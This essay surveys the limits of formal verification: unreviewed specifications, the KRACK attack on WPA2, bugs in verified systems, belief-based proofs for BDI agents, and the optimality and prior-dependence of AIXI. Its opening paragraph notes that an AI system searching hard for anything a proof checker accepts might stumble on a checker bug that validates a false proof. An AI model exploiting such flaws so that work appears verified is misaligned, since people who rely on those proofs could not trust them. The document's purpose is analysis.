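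*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) presents a tiny bogus proof that the proof checker Lean displayed as correct. The error was in a function that cuts pieces out of text, not in Lean's kernel, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. An AI system that searches hard for anything the software will accept might come across such an error without anyone intending it. Checking important proofs with independently written software makes it much less likely that a false proof will be accepted.

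For software, the statement is the larger problem. The proofs about Signal take up 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. Nobody has to read the proofs, which are about 250 times as long, but somebody should read the specifications and descriptions, and those are more than twice the length of the whole seL4 kernel.

Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports the same division of labour in a cryptography project. People spent most of their effort on the statements and definitions, which they reviewed over dozens of rounds. For a full cryptographic protocol, someone may have to audit a thousand lines of Lean, but the team still found this considerably easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.

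Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true. Anthropic writes that a formal proof should not replace an explanation that people can follow, and it published a guide to Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires each submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) observes that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

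Someone who uses libexpat to open a file has less need for such an explanation, because they only need the theorem to be true and to cover the program on their computer. If an AI system can produce a new proof whenever the program changes, an unclear proof is also much less of a problem than it was when people had to repair proofs by hand. The specification can often stay the same from one version to the next, and reviewing it once is a better use of people's time than reading the proof.

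### Specifications that nobody reviews

Keles doubts that this review will happen. When seL4 and the C compiler CompCert were called "formally verified", people could reasonably assume that the theorems were meaningful. Proving them was so hard, and mattered so much to the researchers' reputations, that few would have spent years on an empty statement. Other experts also examined the theorems and built further systems on top of them, and people still found bugs. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold. The number of people who can judge a specification has not grown nearly as much.

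He adds that a bug report is easier to trust than a proof of correctness, which depends on its whole trusted base. He would like people to say which properties of a piece of software have been proved instead of describing it as "formally verified".

The fuzz tests partly address this concern. They existed before the project, so Claude did not choose the properties, and any programmer can read a few lines like the ones above. The translation of these tests into Rocq and the models of RISC-V and Linux are harder to judge. All 239 theorems share the same models, so an error in them could affect every proof, but one careful review of them would also benefit every proof.

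*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), from a company that sells verification services, similarly argues that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions now that proofs are easy to produce. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, since customers would still pay experts for that work. But the experience of people with no service to sell supports the same conclusion.

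*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), for example, describes an attempt to prove properties of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. Python has a reference manual but no precise written definition, so in unusual cases "correct" means whatever CPython does. AI agents therefore copied CPython's functions into Lean line by line and compared each copy with the original on tens of thousands of inputs. The agents then proved theorems about the copies. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for errors that can crash CPython or corrupt memory.

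The method is good at finding places where the program violates an obvious rule, but less useful for deciding whether an odd result is a mistake. If CPython rounds a number strangely, the copy will round it the same way, and a proof that the two agree will still succeed. Someone has to decide what Python should do before a proof can show that CPython does it.

### A secure handshake and an insecure network

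A theorem can also be worthwhile and correctly proved, yet not cover the way a system fails. This happened with WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks. When a device joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, the box that connects it to the internet. This "handshake" gives both a fresh secret key. In 2005, Changhua He, John Mitchell and colleagues proved that the key stays secret and that each side can be sure of the other's identity.

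Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2 twelve years later, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017). The device installs the key after it receives the third message and then sends the fourth. If the fourth message gets lost, the access point resends the third, and the device installs the same key again. An attacker can cause this by blocking the fourth message.

Installing the key again resets a counter that numbers the packets of data. WPA2 encrypts each packet by combining it with a string of bits that depends on the key and the counter. Once the counter starts again from the beginning, the device uses the same strings twice. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be two packets encrypted with the same string $K$, and let $\oplus$ be the operation that compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The attacker sees $C_1 = P_1 \oplus K$ and $C_2 = P_2 \oplus K$, and can calculate

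$$C_1 \oplus C_2 = P_1 \oplus P_2.$$

The string $K$ has cancelled out. If $P_1$ is 1010, $P_2$ is 0011 and $K$ is 0110, the attacker sees 1100 and 0101, which combine to 1001. Many packets have predictable contents, so the attacker may already know that $P_1$ is 1010. Combining this with 1001 gives 0011, which is the secret packet $P_2$.

The attacker never learns the key or impersonates either side, so the 2005 theorem remains true. Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that the proof's model of the handshake did not include when a device installs the key. The fault was in the standard itself, and Windows and Apple's iOS escaped this version of the attack because they violated the standard by ignoring the repeated third message.

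A better theorem would also have required that a device never use the same key and counter value for two different packets. This requirement is easy to state once someone has thought of it, and trying to verify it would have exposed the problem. The proofs about Signal have the advantage of covering the code that actually runs, not only an idealised exchange of messages, but they would still not rule out an attack that violates none of the properties in their specification.

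### Where the bugs in verified systems lay

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues systematically looked for such failures in three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system is a group of computers that work together over a network, for instance to keep copies of the same data. The researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong answers.

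Eleven of these bugs were in the unverified code that connects the verified code to the network, disk and operating system. Three were in specifications and two were in the verification tools. One of those tools could treat a crash of the prover as a successful proof. None of the bugs was in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate.

Later cases fit this pattern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a fuzz test of a version of zlib that had a correctness proof in Lean. The test exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory for every Lean program. Symbolic Software (2026) examined libcrux, a verified cryptographic library by the company Cryspen, and reported two bugs in the mathematical specification of an encryption method and one in a correctness proof that the documentation called complete.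 The two companies were in a public dispute at the time, and Cryspen had just stated that nobody had found bugs in the verified code.

The verified parts have held up very well. seL4's developers cite a study that tested C compilers with Csmith, a program that generates random C code. The study found code that was translated wrongly by every compiler except the version of CompCert then under development, where six years of processor time turned up no such errors. As with seL4, the remaining errors are mostly where the verified code depends on something outside the proof. This is discouraging for AI systems, because so much of what matters about them is not in any model that researchers have written down.

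### Why "does not crash" is easy to state

A crash is a failure in any program, and so is reading memory that belongs to something else. A tool can therefore detect these errors without a description of what the program is supposed to do, and one sentence can serve as the specification for 239 entry points.

Most other mistakes have no such signature. A booking program that sells one seat to two people exits normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls these logic bugs, which break implicit rules about how software should work. They rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Once someone has thought of the rule, it may be simple to write down:

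$$\text{for all bookings } i \neq j, \quad \mathrm{seat}(i) \neq \mathrm{seat}(j).$$

Even this is wrong if the theatre has more than one performance. With the date added, it still wrongly forbids reselling a seat after a cancellation unless it excludes cancelled bookings. Each correction depends on knowledge about theatres that isn't in the code.

Keles compares software to a car. Engineers can describe precisely what an engine should do, and the same is true of a database. There is no formula for a good seat, because that depends on who sits in it. He thinks people can prove particular facts about the parts of a program closest to its users, but that those parts have no single definition of correctness.

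An AI assistant that answers questions is at the far end of this range. Claude could perhaps prove that the software running the assistant never crashes, but the theorem would hold even if the assistant told a parent to give a child a fatal dose of medicine. Someone could add a rule that doses must agree with a published table. The rule would then need exceptions for children with kidney disease, doctors who have good reasons to depart from the table, and novelists who want a character to get the dose wrong. A definition of "behaves well" has to cover all of these requests and those that nobody has thought of yet.

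## An agent proved never to choose what it believes is unsafe

Engineers can avoid describing the outside world by proving something about a system's decisions instead of their results. Dennis and colleagues did this for rescue robots, satellites and a car with cruise control. In each case a small program makes the high-level decisions. The researchers proved, for example, that the program never tells the car to accelerate unless it believes the distance to the car in front is safe. This proof doesn't rule out a crash, because the belief may be false.

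### Beliefs, goals and plans

The program follows the belief-desire-intention design, or BDI. Its beliefs are the facts it has stored about itself and its surroundings, and they may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. A programmer also writes a list of plans, which specify what the agent does about a goal or an event if it holds certain beliefs. Slightly simplified, the plans for cruise control in a single lane are:

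```
goal "drive at the speed limit":
    if it believes safe and the driver is using neither pedal: accelerate
    otherwise: wait
when the belief safe disappears:
    if the driver is not braking: brake
when the driver accelerates:
    if it believes safe and the driver is not braking: accelerate
when the driver brakes:
    brake
```

Here, saying that the agent "believes" the distance is safe means only that the fact `safe` is in its store or follows from the store by the agent's own rules.

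On the satellites, a conventional control system operates the thrusters, and a separate layer of software turns sensor readings into simple facts, so the agent does not handle raw measurements. If the fuel pressure at a thruster's outlet drops below 1, for example, this layer reports that the thruster is broken, and the agent decides whether to switch to the second fuel line. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, explain that this division makes verification feasible, because the control system deals with a huge and possibly infinite range of values, but the agent only moves between separate states.

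### Exploring every input

A model checker is a program that explores all possible runs of a system and tests whether a property holds in each. Many model checkers work on a simplified description of the system, but the one in these studies, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), runs the agent's actual code. It uses a modified version of the software that executes Java programs. This version can go back to an earlier point in a run and take a different branch.

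The researchers first read the code of the layer that reports facts to the agent and list every fact it could report. Cruise control in a single lane has four: the distance is safe, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is accelerating, and the driver is braking. Each time the agent acts, a test environment chooses at random which of these facts to report. AJPF explores both outcomes of every random choice.

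Four facts can combine in $2^4 = 16$ ways after each action, which gives about a trillion possible sequences after ten actions. But many sequences leave the agent in the same state, and AJPF needs to examine each state only once. For the cruise-control agent, it examined 7,127 states.

Some combinations are absurd, such as a driver who brakes and accelerates at once. They make the search longer, but a broken sensor could produce them, so it is useful to know that the property still holds in those cases. The proof also assumes that the environment changes the facts only when the agent acts, as if choosing a plan took no time. This simplification is more worrying, because it means the proof does not cover a car in front that brakes while a real agent is still working through its plans.

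### From outcomes to beliefs

The usual way to write a safety property is

$$\Box\,\neg\,\text{bad}.$$

The box means "at every moment from now on" and ¬ means "not", so the formula reads "at every moment, nothing bad is happening", or more simply "nothing bad ever happens". Dennis and colleagues replace it with

$$\Box\,\mathbf{B}\,\neg\,\text{bad},$$

where **B** means "the agent believes that". This reads "at every moment, the agent believes that nothing bad is happening".

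They paraphrase the second formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", which is a little weaker than the formula itself. An agent with unplugged sensors may have no beliefs about danger at all, so it never believes that something bad is happening, but it doesn't believe that all is well either.

Neither formula implies the other. A false alarm violates the formula about beliefs even though nothing bad has happened, and an unnoticed danger violates only the formula about the world.

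To connect beliefs with choices, Fisher, Dennis and Webster add a rule about intentions:

$$\mathbf{B}(\varphi \Rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{bad}) \;\Rightarrow\; \neg\,\mathbf{I}\,\varphi.$$

The diamond means "at some moment in the future" and **I** means "the agent intends". If the agent believes that achieving $\varphi$ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend $\varphi$. AJPF cannot check this rule as it stands, because in its language **B** applies only to single facts, not to statements about consequences. It has proved more modest theorems, such as "the car accelerates only if the agent believes `safe`".

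The researchers give several reasons for proving claims about the agent's beliefs rather than about outcomes. Nobody can be certain what an action will do without a precise model of the real world, which nobody has. A proof about beliefs does not need one. A detailed world model also contains assumptions that even its writers may overlook. When the proof is about beliefs, anyone who wants a conclusion about the world has to add the assumptions to the theorem, where others can see them. Finally, the agent has a finite number of choices, but their effects are typically infinite.

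Fisher, Dennis and Webster also compare the agent to a person. We usually accept that someone behaved safely if they considered the information they had and competently chose the safest option they could see. The comparison is reasonable for judging a decision, but a passenger also wants to know how often the driver's information is wrong. Neither this theorem nor the one about an agent that maximises expected utility shows that.

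### Robots, satellites and cars

In the search-and-rescue study, a robot searches a grid of squares for a person buried under rubble. AJPF proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. The belief that the area is empty can be false, because the program records that the robot is in a new square before it sends the command to move there. If the wheels jammed, the robot would stay where it was but record a visit to every square and conclude that the area was empty, and the theorem would still hold. The researchers acknowledge that this shortcut in the program would be dangerous in practice.

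A second robot lifts the rubble. The researchers wanted to show that if messages between the robots always arrive, and the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter will eventually believe that the person is free. Checking both robots together took 254 states and 78 seconds. Checking each robot alone took 80 states and 25 seconds in total, after which a short logical argument combined the results. Savings like this matter because the method is slow, as the times from a dual-core laptop show:

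| Agent | What AJPF proved | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue robot, 3 × 3 grid | If it believes it can leave, it believes it has found the person or the area is empty | 52 | 31 s |
| Rescue robot, 6 × 6 grid | The same | 187 | 14 min |
| Satellite, no faults | If plans arrive and work, it eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 12 s |
| Satellite, any of three thrusters may fail | If plans arrive and work, it eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 19 min |
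| Leader of four satellites | If all respond, a square formation is eventually followed by a line, as far as the leader believes | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min |
| Cruise control, one lane | It accelerates only if it believes the distance is safe | 7,127 | 7 min |
| Cruise control, several lanes | It changes lane only if it believes that side is safe | 8,366 | 23 min |

The satellite results cover fewer inputs than "every combination" suggests. The researchers had to limit what the environment could report, for instance to a single position in the formation. They also proved that a satellite recovers from a broken thruster, but only for faults in one of the three thrusters, because allowing faults in all three made the problem too large. They list the permitted inputs beside each result, so readers can see what the proof leaves out.

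### A million lane changes

For the car that can change lanes, AJPF proved

$$\Box(\mathbf{A}\,\text{change right} \Rightarrow \mathbf{B}\,\text{safe right})$$

and the same for the left, where **A** means that the agent has just taken the action. Suppose a fleet of these cars makes a million lane changes. In 1 of every 1,000, the perception software reports a safe lane that is not safe, and 1 in 50 of these errors ends in a collision. The expected number of collisions is

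$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{50} = 20.$$

In all 20 cases the agent believed that the lane was safe, so the theorem holds. It would also hold if the perception software were wrong every time and caused 20,000 collisions. Further proofs about the agent's decisions would not reduce either number.

### Adding assumptions about the world

The missing link is the assumption that the agent is right whenever it believes a lane is safe:

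$$\Box(\mathbf{B}\,\text{safe right} \Rightarrow \text{safe right}).$$

Together with the theorem, this implies that the car moves right only when the lane really is safe. Dennis and colleagues took this step for the rescue robot, proving that it eventually finds the person if its sensors and motors always work correctly and the person stays in one square. If the person can crawl from square to square, the proof fails, because the two might keep missing each other.

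Somebody then has to justify the assumption that the sensors are always right. In the fleet it is false 1,000 times, and the theorem no longer applies once the sensors have been wrong. It is more realistic to assume a limit on the error rate. If perception is wrong in a fraction $p$ of lane changes, and 1 in 50 errors still ends in a collision, a million changes bring $20{,}000\,p$ collisions on average. To keep this below one, $p$ must be below 1 in 20,000. Showing that by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about 60,000 lane changes without a single error, in the same mix of weather, light and traffic as the fleet will meet. The result would be a statistical estimate and would still leave out collisions with other causes, such as a steering fault.

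Dennis and colleagues hoped to bring probabilities into the method. They suggest that a future theorem might show that if an agent's sensor data and actions are each right 98% of the time, then in 97% of cases the agent would never come to believe that it was in a bad state. Even this theorem would be about the agent's beliefs rather than its actual state. In MIRI's interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher said that his group could verify either agents or probabilities at that time and was still working on combining them.

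The cruise-control study comes closer to proving something about outcomes because it builds on a proof about motion. Loos, Platzer and Nistor had proved in 2011 that cars do not collide if they follow certain rules, one of which is to accelerate only at a safe distance. Dennis and colleagues wanted to show that their agent obeys these rules even while pursuing goals such as reaching the speed limit. Their theorem covers only acceleration, but the earlier proof also requires a moving car to brake when the distance is not safe. The agent has a plan for braking, but the theorem would still hold if the car kept its speed and hit the one in front.

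Everything also depends on how the car calculates `safe`. Let $x_l$ and $v_l$ be the position and speed of the leading car, $x_f$ and $v_f$ those of the following car, $\varepsilon$ the reaction time, $A$ the greatest acceleration, and $b$ and $B$ the weakest and strongest braking. The distance is safe if

$$x_l - x_f + \frac{v_l^2}{2B} \;>\; v_f\,\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}A\varepsilon^2 + \frac{(v_f + A\varepsilon)^2}{2b}.$$

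This is the condition for the car and the wall, with the leading car's braking distance added on the left. The formula that Dennis and colleagues print omits the terms that multiply the follower's speed by the reaction time, which may be only a misprint. For two cars at 30 metres per second, with $\varepsilon$ = 0.5, $A$ = 2 and $b$ = $B$ = 5, the printed formula accepts a gap of 36 centimetres, while the full one requires more than 21 metres. An agent that received `safe` from the wrong formula would still satisfy the theorem.

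### What the theorem is good for

The method is good at finding faulty decision rules. Before anyone tried to verify the satellite software, it was already working and its developers had tested it in simulation and on laboratory hardware. Failed proof attempts then revealed situations for which the agent had no suitable plan, such as a thruster breaking again just after a repair. In another case, a satellite given a new destination while recovering from a fault could try to move to two places at once. Testers can easily miss bugs that depend on the order in which two events arrive, but a model checker tries every order its inputs allow.

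The method can also help with certification, in which a company has to convince a regulator that a system is safe. The safety case for a piloted aircraft usually just assumes that the pilot will try to keep it safe. With an unmanned aircraft, the regulator can ask for evidence about the decisions themselves. Fisher, Dennis and Webster translated three of the Rules of the Air, which human pilots must follow, into formulas about an agent's beliefs and verified them in a simulated environment. An aircraft must turn right if another approaches head-on, make its turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise, and not taxi without permission. The first became

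$$\Box(\mathbf{B}\,\text{object approaching} \Rightarrow \mathbf{B}\,\text{direction right}).$$

Writing rules this precisely can reveal conflicts between them. Suppose the agent is making a routine turn near an aerodrome, has no special instructions, and detects an aircraft approaching head-on. The first formula requires it to believe that its direction is to the right, and the formula for aerodromes forbids this. A human pilot would presumably avoid the collision and explain later, but a programmer has to decide in advance which rule takes priority. As with ACAS Xu, following the rules does not guarantee that the aircraft will miss each other.

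A third use is assigning blame. Fisher, Dennis and Webster want to distinguish an agent that caused danger by accident from one that did so knowingly. If a car has crashed and a proof shows that its agent changes lane only when it believes the lane is safe, investigators can focus on the sensors and the software that interprets them.

This means the decision rules are not at fault, but the people who designed the car may be. One designer might have the agent believe a lane is safe only after a working sensor has reported it clear. Another might have it believe so whenever no sensor has reported a car. Both agents satisfy the theorem, but if the sensor fails, the first stays in its lane and the second pulls out.

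### Recent uses and language models

Researchers still use the method for robots. In *Safe-ROS* (2025), a BDI agent serves as a robot's safety function, and AJPF checks that the agent's behaviour meets formal safety requirements. The method suits a safety function because it can be much smaller than the software it protects. Fisher told MIRI that an agent's rules stay fairly readable as their number grows, but that the proof techniques do not scale as well. He expected verifying very large agents to be infeasible and wanted to keep the agent as small as possible.

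*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a BDI agent for a rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste. The agent would make the decisions, and neural networks would do only narrow tasks such as recognising objects in images. An inspector could ask why the rover can't go to a certain point. The rover would try the instruction without moving and answer that, according to its map, the point is too close to a storage drum. Such answers would let the inspector test the safety rules one at a time, but they would not reveal whether someone had moved a drum since the rover received its map.

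The method does not apply directly to a large language model, because the model has no explicit store of beliefs. The contents of a BDI agent's store determine whether it believes `safe`. A language model has billions of numerical parameters and its input text. It may write that a lane is clear, but the computation that selects its next action need not depend on that sentence. Researchers can train a second program to estimate what the model takes to be true from the network's internal activity, but a theorem about beliefs would then depend on the accuracy of those estimates.

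Searching for counterexamples would also be much harder with a language model, because it has far too many possible inputs to try one by one. AJPF had 16 combinations of facts to try after each action of the cruise-control agent. A language model also has no list of plans whose conditions a person or program could inspect.

One solution, which Fisher recommends in the slides *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, is to use machine learning for recognising patterns and adapting, and symbolic agents for making decisions. He told MIRI that in his group's systems, separate modules produce plans and the agent chooses among them. A language model could be one of these modules, with a small verified agent that carries out a plan only if it believes the plan is safe. But if the agent gets that belief from the language model, a mistake by the model has the same effect as a faulty lane sensor.

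## AIXI, an agent defined to choose the best action

Unlike the agent in the cruise-control study, which receives its beliefs from other software, AIXI forms its own, starting from every world that a computer could simulate. It exists only as a mathematical definition, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Under this definition, AIXI always chooses the action with the highest expected reward. This does not guarantee good results, because the expectation depends on AIXI's starting beliefs, and some starting beliefs make it do badly forever.

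### Building the formula

At each step $t$, the AIXI agent takes an action $a_t$, and its environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. An environment $\nu$ is a rule that gives the probability of each percept given the actions and percepts so far. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the agent's next action.

If the agent knew its environment and had two steps left, its best first action would be

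$$a_1 = \arg\max_{a_1}\sum_{e_1}\max_{a_2}\sum_{e_2}(r_1+r_2)\,\nu(e_1e_2\mid a_1a_2).$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum averages the total reward over the possible second percepts. The inner maximum picks the best second action separately for each first percept, because the agent will have seen that percept before choosing. The outer sum then averages the result over the possible first percepts, and "arg max" selects the best first action.

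AIXI does not know its environment, so it replaces $\nu$ with a weighted mixture of all the candidates:

$$\xi(e_{1:m}\mid a_{1:m})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:m}\mid a_{1:m}).$$

Here $e_{1:m}$ are the percepts from step 1 to step $m$, and $\mathcal M$ contains every environment whose probabilities a program can compute, or at least approximate from below. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(\nu)$ of an environment $\nu$ is the length in bits of its shortest program. The weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ are AIXI's prior, its beliefs before it receives any percepts.

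Suppose one environment has a 10-bit program and shows the result of a fair coin toss at each step, while another has a 20-bit program and always shows heads. The first starts with $2^{10}$ = 1,024 times the weight of the second. Each time heads comes up, this ratio halves, because heads has probability one half in the first environment and probability one in the second. After ten heads in a row the two have equal weight, and after twenty the second is 1,024 times as likely as the first.

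At step $k$, after a history $h$ of actions and percepts, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}(r_k+\dots+r_m)\,\xi(e_{k:m}\mid h,\,a_{k:m}).$$

This is the general formula for maximising expected utility, with the sum of the rewards as the utility function and the mixture $\xi$ as the probabilities. Many later papers drop the final step $m$ and discount future rewards, so that each reward counts a little less than the one before. The value $V_\nu^\pi$ of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ is then the expected discounted reward, scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step has value 1.

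### Why no computer can run it

To compute $K(\nu)$, a program would have to confirm that no shorter program produces the same environment. Some shorter programs run for a long time without producing anything, and determining whether they ever will requires solving the halting problem.

AIXI is harder to compute than the halting problem alone would suggest. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that it is not even "limit computable", meaning that no program can produce a series of guesses about AIXI's next action that always settles on a correct answer. One difficulty is that two actions may be equally good, so improving approximations keep reversing their order. The paper also constructs a limit computable version that accepts any action within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. Finding such a policy is still undecidable, because nobody can tell when the guesses have settled.

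*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes algorithms that approximate AIXI and improve as they get more computation. The brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to improve steadily.

### What "optimal" means for AIXI

AIXI's value in the mixture is a weighted average of its values in the individual environments:

$$V_\xi^\pi=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}w_\nu V_\nu^\pi,\qquad w_\nu=2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

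Hutter defined AIXI to be Bayes-optimal, which means that no policy has a higher average reward across environments when they are weighted by AIXI's own prior. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed the same average as a measure of machine intelligence, so AIXI has the highest possible intelligence on that measure by definition.

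A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) that AIXI has this property. AIXI has the highest possible weighted average reward across environments, and all the weights are positive. A policy that did at least as well everywhere and better somewhere would have a higher average than AIXI, which is impossible.

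Hutter also proved a stronger guarantee. He calls a policy self-optimising in a class of environments if its average reward per step approaches the best possible average in every environment in the class. He proved that if any policy is self-optimising in a class, then so is the Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises expected reward over a weighted mixture of the environments in that class. The proof compares the policies' shortfalls, which are how far their average rewards fall below the best possible average. The Bayes-optimal agent's shortfall in the real environment, multiplied by that environment's weight, cannot exceed the self-optimising policy's weighted average shortfall across the class, so the agent's shortfall approaches zero as the other policy's does. For example, if the weight is 0.01 and the self-optimising policy's average shortfall has fallen to 0.0001, the agent's shortfall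 is at most 0.01.

The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states in which the agent can always return to any state, so that no mistake is permanent. It doesn't apply to the class of all computable environments. In one of these, the agent chooses between two doors at the first step. The left door leads to a reward of 1 forever and the right door to 0 forever. In another, the rewards are swapped. A policy that does well in one does badly in the other, so no policy is self-optimising in both.

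### Every policy is Pareto optimal

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from any other agent.

Suppose someone proposes a policy that is better than always waiting. The two policies must differ somewhere, for example after a certain history of six steps, when the waiting agent waits and the proposed one acts. An environment could reproduce those six steps, then give a reward of 1 forever to an agent that waits at step 7 and 0 forever to any other. This environment is computable because a program can list the six steps. The waiting agent does better in it, so the proposed policy is not at least as good in every environment.

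The same construction works for any policy and any rival. Leike and Hutter call these environments "buddy environments" because they reward one policy and punish its competitors. They are simple enough that the result also holds for much smaller classes of environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), for instance, proves it for a class that excludes environments that may stop producing percepts.

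### The dogmatic prior

Bayes-optimality distinguishes between policies, but which policy is optimal depends on the prior. For any computable policy $\pi$, Leike and Hutter construct a prior that makes AIXI follow $\pi$.

They start with an ordinary mixture $\xi$ and add an environment $\nu$. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ produces percepts with the same probabilities as $\xi$. After the first departure from $\pi$, it gives a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture is

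$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. It still gives some weight to every computable environment, as the definition of AIXI requires.

While AIXI follows $\pi$, both parts of the mixture predict the same percepts, so nothing it sees can shift its belief from one to the other. It always gives $\nu$ a probability of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. Departing from $\pi$ brings nothing if $\nu$ is the real environment and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most

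$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1<\varepsilon.$$

Following $\pi$ is therefore the only optimal choice as long as its expected value under $\xi$ stays above $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, AIXI will keep following any policy from which it expects more than 1% of the maximum reward. Leike and Hutter give the example of guessing a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI keep following a policy that gets only every third bit right, although tossing a coin would get half of them.

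Choosing such a prior amounts to choosing a programming language, because program lengths depend on the language. In a contrived language, the shortest programs describe worlds that punish any departure from $\pi$. The choice of language hardly matters for pure prediction. Any general-purpose language can run programs from any other through an interpreter of fixed length, so changing the language adds only a limited number of wrong predictions. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, whereas a predictor sees the next bit even when its prediction was wrong.

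Leike and Hutter consider their languages unnatural, but "natural" is difficult to define in a way that excludes them. One could require that a natural language have a short interpreter for an ordinary language. The dogmatic language meets this requirement, since its interpreter takes only 7 bits for $\varepsilon$ = 0.01. Also requiring a short interpreter in the other direction would exclude languages built around complicated policies, but not those built around simple ones such as "always wait". It would also leave open which language counts as ordinary.

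Scores on the intelligence measure also depend on the choice of language. Every computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores almost the maximum in some language, and an AIXI built for one language can score almost the minimum in another. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

### An agent that waits forever

A much smaller example has the same problem. An agent can wait, which always brings a reward of 0.2, or it can act. It gives a probability of 0.9 to a world in which acting even once brings a reward of 0 at every step from then on. It gives the remaining 0.1 to a world in which acting brings 1 every time. Acting is therefore worth

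$$0.9\times 0+0.1\times 1=0.1,$$

which is less than 0.2, so the agent waits. Waiting brings the same reward in both worlds, so the agent learns nothing, and it makes the same choice at the next step and every later one. If the second world is real, it loses 0.8 per step forever.

Hutter proved that AIXI's predictions about the value of its own policy become accurate in the long run. They are accurate here, since the agent expects 0.2 from waiting and gets 0.2, but it never finds out what it would have got from acting.

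Waiting is reasonable if the agent has good reasons for the probability of 0.9. The theorem that the agent maximises expected reward holds whether or not those reasons are good.

The agent refuses to experiment because a bad result would be permanent. If acting in the first world instead brought 0 only for that step, and each later reward counted for 0.9 of the one before, the agent could try acting once and go back to waiting if it failed. The value of this plan is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.262, so the agent would try it.

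Even without permanent harm, a Bayesian agent can give up too early. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a risky action that gives 0 at first but may start to give 1 at some unknown time. The agent assigns a probability of one half to the risky action never giving 1. At the first step, trying the risky action once and returning to the safe one if it fails is worth 0.5875, which is better than the safe action's 0.5. But if the agent tries the risky action at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will never give 1 rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If the risky action starts to give 1 at step 101, the agent misses half of the possible reward from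 then on.

### Agents that never stop exploring

Asymptotic optimality is a stricter requirement that does not refer to a prior. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment $\nu$,

$$V_\nu^*(h_{<t})-V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

with probability 1. Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, and $V_\nu^*$ is the value of the best policy for someone who knows the environment. For weak asymptotic optimality, only the average of this gap over time has to approach zero. The waiting agent fails both tests, because in the second world its gap is always 0.8.

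Laurent Orseau proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) that AIXI fails them as well. The main idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. The result does not depend on a contrived choice of language.

Other agents pass by exploring more. An agent using Thompson sampling draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then draws again. In the small example, each draw has a 10% chance of selecting the world in which acting is rewarded, so the chance that the agent is still waiting after 50 draws is about 0.5%. This exploration makes Thompson sampling weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends it as a way to reduce AIXI's dependence on a good prior.

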